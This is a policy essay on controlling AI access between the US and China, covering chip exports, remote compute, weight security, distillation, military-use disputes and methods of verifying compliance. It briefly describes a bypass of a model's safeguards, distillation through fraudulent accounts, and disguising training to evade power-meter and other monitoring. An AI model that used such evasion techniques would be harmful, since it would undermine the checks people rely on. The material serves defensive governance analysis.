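The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, after Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to export that chip and similar ones case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a cap on shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers. After the sale, Chinese buyers must screen their own customers so that foreign militaries can't use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm Fenwick adds that exporters must verify that recipients won't pass model weights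 trained on the chips to users whom BIS doesn't know about. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, compliance with these two conditions depends largely on the buyer's honesty.

On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records, which are described in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military, but they could still qualify because the licensing rule screens buyers against other government lists.

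In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China despite US export approvals, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was also restricting deliveries. It requires its own import licences, and most of the chips that Washington licensed for each company must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

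Sales of the H200 and related chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October, before Nvidia stopped shipping them without explaining why. Financial Express, citing Reuters, also reports that around 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. These figures are hard to reconcile. If that quarter's sales had included all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Customers may have paid for many of them at other times, or the count may be too high.

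For much of 2026, Beijing restricted Nvidia's H200 chips at least as much as Washington did, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. An offer of more H200s would therefore be worth little in negotiations. Nvidia's newer chips might be worth more, since Chinese companies have made some effort to use them abroad.

### Rented computing

Companies that can't buy advanced AI chips can rent computing time on them instead. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries in those countries. According to Quartz (2026), that loophole opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era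 rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded a year later with guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls to rented computing. Exporters and data centre operators anywhere in the world need a licence if American chips will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to one data centre or several that work as a unit. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use,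 according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

At the H100 speed used in the previous section, 750 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, in about seven weeks. Training a model that requires 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips more than four years. The threshold would therefore allow the training of models like those of 2024 but seriously slow the training of much larger ones.

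It does far less to limit the use of agents. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, 750 of the chips could produce about 370,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 7,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. A customer could also spread its agents over several unconnected data centres, because separate agents don't need the fast links between chips that training needs.

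The rule also has a legal weakness. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would let it regulate rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that its 2023 rule already covered them. Data centres with large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to know how many will comply. Chips are also physically diverted. Nvidia's advanced B300 chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

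### Model weights

In January 2025 the US government issued a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. The government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal may not matter much, because companies that sell access to closed models don't want to export the weights, and preventing theft depends on the developer's own security rather than on a licence requirement.

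One useful defence against the theft of a model's weights is to cap how fast a server can send out data, because the weights are a very large file. Suppose they take up a terabyte, and one server produces text for 1,000 users at 50 tokens a second each. At about four bytes per token, the server needs to send only 200 kilobytes a second. If the company caps the connection at that rate, a thief who controls the server would need about 58 days to copy the weights, even using the whole connection. Without the cap, a fast connection could carry the file in less than 15 minutes.

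The cap does not stop an employee who walks out with a disk, or a spy who changes the setting. Developers can require two people to approve any access to the weights, keep them encrypted, and limit how many sites hold a copy. Each of these measures slows research, which is a real drawback for a company in a race. Serving military customers also makes it harder to limit the number of sites, because running a model on a classified network usually means putting another copy there.

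When a developer releases a model's weights openly, others can get the model without stealing it, and both the developer and governments lose control over who uses it.

### Accounts with a running model

A company that keeps its weights private can choose its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly ones that build or defend important software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had a similar model. Later that month Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had got into the model through a contractor's systems. Even when a company has few customers, many employees and suppliers could let someone else in.

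A government can also order a company to cut off users, but it may not be able to control which users lose access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, to comply, it had to disable both models for everyone. A website usually doesn't know its users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

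Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but the only detailed account of the reasons is Anthropic's, and the company had an interest in downplaying the danger. The suspension was brief, but it showed that a government can shut down a service within hours, which nobody can do to weights that people have already downloaded.

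Customers can also use a service for distillation, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so each account could look ordinary.

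These figures come from Anthropic itself. If they are accurate, and its September allegation that Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges is too, exposing the practice did little to stop it. Identity checks and usage limits would make copying harder, but they would also inconvenience honest customers.

### How long denial lasts

The measured gap between closed and open-weight models roughly shows how long a company can keep an ability to itself. Open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026, and by 3 to 12 months depending on the ability. Companies also have a new model for some time before they release it, perhaps two months for American companies.

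| How others get the ability | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| They steal the weights | Hours to months after a break-in, depending on security |
| They download a similar open-weight model | 4 months on average after the closed model's release, with a range of 3 to 12 |
| The same, counted from when the developer first has the model | 6 months on average, with a range of 5 to 14 |
| They build their own advanced chip industry, then train a model | Many years |

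The estimates for open-weight models come from general tests, so a dangerous skill may spread faster or slower than they indicate. Competitors can't easily train on a model's answers if the company never sells it to the public, so a restricted release should lengthen the delay before they catch up. The delay also applies to one ability at a time, so the leader can always keep its newest model to itself while the abilities of last year's model spread.

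A six-month delay is valuable if defenders can use the time. A software company can fix a security flaw in weeks, though a hospital may keep running the faulty version for years. If an AI can design a pathogen, defenders have nothing comparable to fix, and the delay may only postpone the danger.

The United States and China could keep certain dangerous AI capabilities from others for longer by agreeing that no company in either country may publish the weights of a model that has them. China would probably give up more, since its companies rely on open models to win customers, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones. Beijing would therefore suspect a commercial motive. A rule that covered only models that tests show can help with hacking or weapons design would be easier to accept than one that covered all frontier models.

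### When a supplier refuses its own military

Companies can also refuse to supply agents to their own country's armed forces, at least for some uses. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose models already ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and said the company had offered to help improve them. He based this objection on the state of the technology, so the limit on autonomous weapons might not have been permanent.

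The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were split between the two sides.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said its contract protected the same principles, but the terms it published allowed all lawful uses and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy, so it partly controls a limit that is supposed to restrain it.

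A private company's refusal had some effect. The Pentagon could not replace the company's models immediately, and the dispute drew public attention to a contract clause that few people would otherwise have read. But a supplier can't deny the military much when a competitor sells something nearly as good, and few companies will risk punishment by a government that is both their customer and their regulator. Suppliers also have trouble seeing how a customer uses their models on a classified network.

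Chinese companies are even less able to refuse military use of their models. The People's Liberation Army can download DeepSeek's open-weight models without asking DeepSeek, and Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. American companies that refuse therefore restrain only the US, and the Pentagon can use this as an argument against them. An agreement that banned the same uses in both countries would remove that argument and stop a company from losing a contract to a less careful competitor.

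### Keeping agents from criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants a gang or terrorist group to have an agent that can shut down a power grid or help make a pathogen. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Chan suggests that the two countries adopt common limits on what models will do in hacking, chemistry and biology. Otherwise attackers will use the model with the weakest safeguards, whichever country it comes from. He also wants the countries to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to have a hotline in case someone disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other.

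Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant replying to Chan, argues that non-proliferation could be easier than other arms control because the US and Chinese governments would be restricting third parties, so neither would have to limit its own AI development. Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, recommends starting with small steps, such as similar safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions.

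Sharing information about attacks could be useful but awkward. If a gang used an American model to study a bank's network and a Chinese one to write the malware, each company would see only half of the plan, and a shared warning could connect the two halves. But the warning would also show the other government what the company can see. American companies would worry that Beijing might call a dissident a malicious actor, and neither government would report hackers who work for it. The countries could begin by sharing technical details of attacks, such as samples of malicious code, without names.

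Common safeguards work on a service, where the company controls the model, but anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Testers would therefore have to strip them from an open-weight model before its release and measure what it can do without them. If the model could then help an amateur make a weapon, the developer would have to keep the weights private, which is a much bigger demand than requiring a chatbot to refuse a list of questions.

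In the same collection, the American expert Michael O'Hanlon suggests screening people who order custom DNA, which could stop an attacker even after an AI model had helped them. Screening is probably worth doing whatever happens to AI, because it doesn't depend on keeping every copy of a model secret.

### What other countries would get

The United States and China can't control access on their own, since a gang with a few good chips can run a downloaded model in any country. Zheng therefore sees US-China cooperation as a starting point for a wider agreement. Other governments would have to guard their data centres, check customers and perhaps give up training certain models, and they would want something in return.

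Washington has promised advanced chips to some Middle Eastern countries subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Under the November rule, it also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or the loss of their standing under US export controls.

A fuller bargain could include computing time in supervised data centres and early warning of security flaws that the newest models find, as well as cheap medical and agricultural AI. Suppliers would give up fairly little by providing the computing time, because many useful services don't need the hacking or biological skills that an agreement would withhold.

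Countries would also need to trust the offer. A hospital in Kenya that had built its records system on Fable 5 in June would have lost the model overnight because of a dispute that didn't involve Kenya. A careful government might therefore prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can switch off. To compete, suppliers would have to promise notice before any cut-off and let customers move to another provider. Hosting the chips inside the country would be a stronger guarantee, but would also make them easier to misuse.

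The larger complaint is that such a system would permanently divide the world into countries that may build powerful AI and countries that may only rent it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has always faced a similar complaint. The Biden-era rule sorted countries into tiers. The November rule abolished the tiers, but a difference in treatment remains. Companies from Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence to receive advanced chips in their own countries, while an American company in the same city is exempt if its supplier files regular reports. Qi warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. He wants the US and China to cooperate on strengthening those countries' ability to manage AI risks instead.

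Supporters of denying access can reply that the hierarchy already exists, because few countries could afford to train a frontier model. An agreement might give the rest more than they have now. But signing it would also commit them never to overcome their disadvantage. That promise would be easier to accept if it covered a few dangerous capabilities, expired unless members renewed it, and gave countries without frontier models a vote on what to restrict.

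The United States and China would also have to supply chips and computing on the same terms. If the United States required inspections in return for its chips while China supplied computing without conditions, many governments would take the Chinese offer. Each power has reason to offer easier terms than the other, because a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on one supplier's AI will find it hard to switch.

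## How compliance could be verified

Many conditions on chip sales and rented computing depend on what buyers and data centres report about themselves. An agreement between the United States and China would depend on reports from two governments that expect each other to cheat, so somebody would have to check them. Each country would declare its AI chips and data centres, inspectors would confirm the declarations, people or instruments would monitor what the declared chips do, and both countries would keep looking for undeclared chips.

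*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way. It points out that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the step where inspectors are least likely to notice. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a country can hide another one. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, which leaves out most military agents.

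### How much there is to find

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that American rules have used. During training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of that length needs about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold. Including its share of the server, network and cooling, each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole run draws about 40 megawatts, as much as about 33,000 American homes.

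Running an agent takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 100 billion weights fits on one server with eight H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for rented chips, that server could run about 80 agents at once. It draws about 11 kilowatts, fills less than a quarter of an ordinary server cabinet, and would take about 990 years to complete the banned training run.

| Work | H100 chips | Power |
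|---|---|---|
| Train with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Train with 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| Train with 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| Run about 80 agents | 8 | 0.01 megawatts |

Large training runs are visible because they need a big building, a strong power supply and about $900 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. Military use of a finished model mostly isn't visible, because the model can run on a server that looks like any other.

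A lower compute limit covers more work that might be dangerous, but it also requires inspectors to find much smaller violations. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the maximum in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, could take place in an ordinary office building.

### Counting and locating chips

Most plans begin with a register of every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for data centres, because few factories make the chips and several smaller sites can train a model together. Inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras so that nobody could move them unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

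The register would have to be very accurate. If it covered a million H100s and 1 percent of them were missing, those 10,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 290 days, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about three. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, since owners have scrapped or resold them without keeping records. Inspectors could ask owners to hand in broken chips from now on, but they could do little about chips that are already untraceable.

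China also makes its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories. Beijing would presumably ask for the same access to the factories that supply American companies. The most important of those are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so an inspection could easily turn into a dispute about sovereignty.

Governments could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. However, anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's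 place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

### Evidence from the chips themselves

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out one of the earliest detailed plans for monitoring training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records showing how training produced those weights, and inspectors would look for snapshots that the records couldn't explain. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

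The snapshots could be rare and still reveal a large run. Suppose each chip saves one at random times, about once every 1,000 days. A hidden run on 1,000 chips for 100 days would leave about 100 snapshots. An eight-chip server running a forbidden job for one day would have less than a 1 percent chance of leaving one.

Shavit's plan needs chips that their owners can't tamper with. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that monitoring based on a chip's own readings still depends on tamper-resistant technology that does not exist. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible substitute, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure and destroys the chip if someone tries to interfere. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

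Even a secure device needs a manufacturer that both countries trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Beijing would be at least as suspicious of an American chip openly designed to report on its owner, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one.

### Evidence from the power supply

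Inspectors can avoid some of this problem by measuring electricity, because every calculation uses some and the operator's software can't falsify a reading from the inspectors' own meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 language models, ran them, or did work unrelated to AI. Their software told the three kinds of work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model's weights at the end of each step, which changes the pattern of current it draws.

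Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. Detection stayed at 99 percent or higher for three of them. For the fourth, it fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, but adding another test raised it to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a government that used them would need more chips or more time, either of which would make the project easier to find by other means.

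That approach requires examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software trained only on permitted work, using recordings of the current an H200 GPU drew while it answered prompts or sat idle. The software raised an alarm whenever the current looked different for several seconds. In a test with 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, it detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

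The method works only if the recording of permitted work contains nothing else. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software learns to treat training as normal and later misses it without any sign of a fault. Kimpson wants inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm goes off. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake.

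Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model. If every chip in the 29,000-chip data centre raised false alarms at the rate seen in that test, inspectors would receive about 3,300 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would affect thousands of chips at once. But the method needs a test on a real data centre before a treaty could rely on it. The closest public work, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, is a simulation in which software detected training hidden in a whole site's power draw.

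Measuring how much computation took place is harder. A chip's energy use per operation depends on its settings, the number format and the data, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips to derive the following limits on what a perfect power meter could rule out.

| What the inspectors can do | Hidden computing, as a share of the machine's declared capacity |
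|---|---|
| Read the power meter only, worst case | Up to 116% |
| Read the power meter only, in a cheating schedule that the researchers worked out | At least 41% |
| Also re-run the declared work, under the strictest conditions | Up to 5.9% |

The worst case exceeds 100 percent because hidden work can use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. If the A100 results held for a data centre with 29,000 H100s, 41 percent of its capacity over 100 days would be about 10²⁶ operations, enough for a complete banned run. At 5.9 percent, the hidden work could reach 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below a limit of 10²⁶ but about 15 times a limit of 10²⁴. Meters could therefore help enforce a high limit on training if inspectors can also re-run the work, but they would be too imprecise to enforce a low one.

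### Network links and sealed records

Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. A data centre would divide its chips into blocks of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each block and very slow ones to the outside.

One full update of a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. A link capped at 200 kilobytes a second, as in the earlier example about theft, could still serve users but would need more than 11 days to send that update, and training requires many thousands of updates. Each block could still train a model on its own. A block of 128 H100s would take 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. The restriction would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though better low-communication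 training methods would weaken it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the network links would calculate a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The operator would keep the data, while the inspectors would receive only the hashes and note when they arrived.

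Months later, the inspectors could choose a hash and ask for the data behind it. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would re-run the calculation without showing the inspectors the contents. If the operator had altered the data in the meantime, the hash would no longer match. If the data were genuine but came from an undeclared job, re-running the declared job would give a different result.

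Inspectors could check a random sample of records rather than all of them. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But if the operator needs to falsify only one record in a million, the same number of checks has only about a 1 in 300 chance of finding one. As with spot checks on missiles, sampling is a poor way to find a single violation, such as one forbidden decision by an agent.

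Cankaya and colleagues propose a system designed to avoid the need for a processor that both countries trust. Optical splitters would copy the light signals so that the operator could confirm that the inspectors were receiving only hashes. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months, but the system is still only a design. It also assumes that someone guards the building against hidden cables and radio transmitters, and it does not address undeclared data centres.

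Engineers have made more progress on checking AI computations by re-running them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check whether a company has trained or run a model as promised. The method divides the computation into blocks, stores hashes of the results and repeats selected blocks inside secure hardware. Because chips round numbers in different ways, it has to accept small differences between the original and repeated results, which a determined government might try to exploit. An agreement would also require a computing centre that both countries trusted with their companies' models, and no such centre exists.

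Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but so far they require a lot of computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the resources needed for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and finds that memory limits how large these workloads can be. A proof that one calculation took place also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

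An agreement might let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes what would convince its author that checks on this were effective. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a hidden training run lost its progress, or re-run outputs so strictly that almost no hidden data could leave with them. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Kimpson and colleagues' best figure, with 5.9 percent of computation hidden, comes close to the first standard but assumes unusually strict conditions.

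### Sites that nobody declared

A satellite can photograph the building, cooling equipment and power lines of a new 40-megawatt data centre, and electricity records can show that someone is using that much power. Neither can show what the chips are computing. Many other facilities use as much electricity, and an aluminium smelter may use ten times more. A government could also divide the data centre's 29,000 chips among six sites of about 5,000 chips, each needing only 7 megawatts. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other evidence.

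The people involved may be a better source of evidence. A frontier training run needs engineers, electricians, suppliers and managers, any of whom could report it. If 1,000 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is above 99 percent. With 20 people, it is about 10 percent, so a small team that runs an existing model for an army is much more likely to keep its secret.

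Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could begin soon after an agreement. But nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's secret nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese or American engineer with access to a military project would expect severe punishment too, so a serious programme would have to offer protection abroad, perhaps for whole families. It would also need a way to deal with false reports, including any arranged by a rival's spies.

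Intelligence agencies already look for such projects without anyone's permission. Their findings are useful to their own government but harder to use in public, because showing the evidence may reveal the source. If the evidence stays secret, other countries would have to decide whether to believe an accusation from a rival of the accused.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this idea furthest. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would examine the hardware, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs and code.

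Inspections of AI companies could probably begin within months, and would make it very hard for a company known to the inspectors to hide a large unapproved training run. But even honest inspectors might take knowledge of better training methods back to their own country. The proposal is technically ready, but it requires more openness than either government has come close to accepting.

Current law gives outsiders much less access. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside American companies would go further, but it isn't law. Domestic inspectors could help future international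 inspectors by working out which records inspections require and how to protect those records, though domestic reports alone would be unlikely to satisfy the other country.

Some preparation for verification has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere to study how the two countries could cooperate on checks and where the limits are. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Those talks could sensibly include technical trials, since both governments could test a meter or a network device on an ordinary data centre without agreeing to any limits.

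### Why proof and secrecy conflict

Missile inspectors could count warheads under their covers without learning their design, but an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the model itself. The training code could be almost as valuable.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, identifies this trade-off between transparency and security as a basic challenge. It also discusses the difficulty of proving a negative. A company can prove that it trained a particular model by showing its records, but to prove that it trained nothing else, it has to account for how every chip was used at every hour. More convincing proof therefore reveals more of the company's business to inspectors.

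Hashes and jointly guarded computing centres would reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, because machines could check secret data while inspectors see only the result. They can't remove it completely, since even a power meter reveals how busy a data centre is, and a chip register shows how much computing power a country has. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information can add to the danger.

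### Checking a ban on military use

The methods that work reasonably well against large training runs become much weaker when the violation is an agent on one military server.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Large training run | Military agent on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Could start once governments grant access | Useful if few chips are missing | Eight chips are easy to miss |
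| Satellite images | Available | Show the building but not the work | Nothing distinctive to see |
| Power and current meters | Tested on single chips | Promising at declared sites | Show that a model is running but not what for |
| Network recorders | Design only | Promising at declared sites | Need access to a secret network |
| Re-running samples | Methods exist, but no jointly trusted centre | Useful at declared sites | Could easily miss a single decision |
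| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start soon | Many people know | Few people know |

The first obstacle is that armed forces keep planning and targeting software on secret networks with no internet connection, and a foreign inspector with access to them could see war plans. An army can also adapt a model on these networks without attracting attention. At the speed assumed above, an eight-chip server would take about two days to train a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of military records.

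The software can also change after an inspection. Inspectors might confirm that a drone waits for an officer's approval before it attacks, and the next day its owner could install a version that doesn't wait. Secure chips could record every version the drone runs, if both countries trusted those chips. But armies have legitimate reasons to update software often, especially when an enemy has found a weakness, and commanders would soon demand an exemption if every update needed a new inspection.

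Even a successful inspection may reveal too much. To prove that a drone can't attack without approval, its owner would have to show how the approval reaches it. The rival would then know that jamming this link makes the drone harmless. A country that complied with the ban would therefore reveal a weakness that a cheating country wouldn't have. Similarly, an inspector who properly tests an agent that recommends targets will find out which targets it misses.

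Sealed records are one possible way to verify compliance. Cankaya and colleagues designed a system of them for data centres, and a similar system could record the use of weapons. For each attack, a drone unit would store the software version, the sensor data, the target and the officer's approval. At midnight, headquarters would combine the hashes of all the day's records into a single hash and send it to the other government. The hash would not reveal the number of attacks. If a drone later appeared to have sunk a civilian ship on its own, its owner could release only that attack's record, and the other government could check it against the hash from that night.

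A sealed record would show that nobody had changed an entry after the unit made it, but not that the entry was true to begin with or that the unit had recorded every attack. An officer's recorded approval might also have followed only two seconds of review. The system would be most useful after an accident, when the owner wants to prove that it didn't intend the attack. It would be least useful against a government that planned to cheat, which could refuse to release the record. There is no known public test of sealed records on weapons.

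A ban on data links between weapons and agents would be easier to check, because inspectors can see whether a cable is there. But neither country is likely to let the other examine its working nuclear launch equipment. They could show a spare set in a neutral place, but inspectors would not know whether the working equipment was the same. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a reference model, because they must first establish that the reference is genuine.

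Another idea is to control the model instead of the weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure chips or network recorders might track even small uses of a frontier model, if its weights stayed encrypted and could run only on monitored chips. Scher and Thiergart consider training AI systems to refuse tasks that break international agreements. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research. Neither idea would help with open-weight models, and both would need large-scale tests against people trying hard to defeat them.

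The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen has none of these arrangements. Each government can still learn something from spies, captured weapons, and whether enemy drones keep attacking when their radio links are jammed, but much of that evidence would arrive only after fighting had begun. For now, a ban on military uses would have to depend mainly on each government's own reasons for keeping it, which are much stronger for nuclear launch decisions than for battlefield drones.

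## Enforcement, sabotage threats and the danger of breakout

A government deciding whether to sign will ask how long it would take to detect cheating by the other side, and how long the cheating would take to produce a significant advantage. If inspectors usually find a violation within three months and the advantage takes two years to develop, an agreement can survive some cheating. If the advantage develops before inspectors usually find the violation, a single violation could ruin the agreement.

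Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and reaching the banned capability before others can respond. Breakout time here is the time a cheater needs to reach that capability, minus the time the other side needs to detect the violation and respond. If it is negative, the cheater finishes first. Nuclear specialists often use the term for the cheater's time alone.

### How long a cheater would need

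Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of them secretly decides to train a model of that size and build a military agent on it. It needs 200 days to collect 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips and install them at hidden sites, 100 days to train the model, and 60 days to turn it into a working agent, for a total of 360 days. The other country notices the first signs after 150 days, then takes 60 days to confirm them and another 60 to choose and carry out a response, for a total of 270 days. Subtracting 270 from 360 gives a breakout time of 90 days. Only the 100 days of training come from a calculation, and the other durations are guesses.

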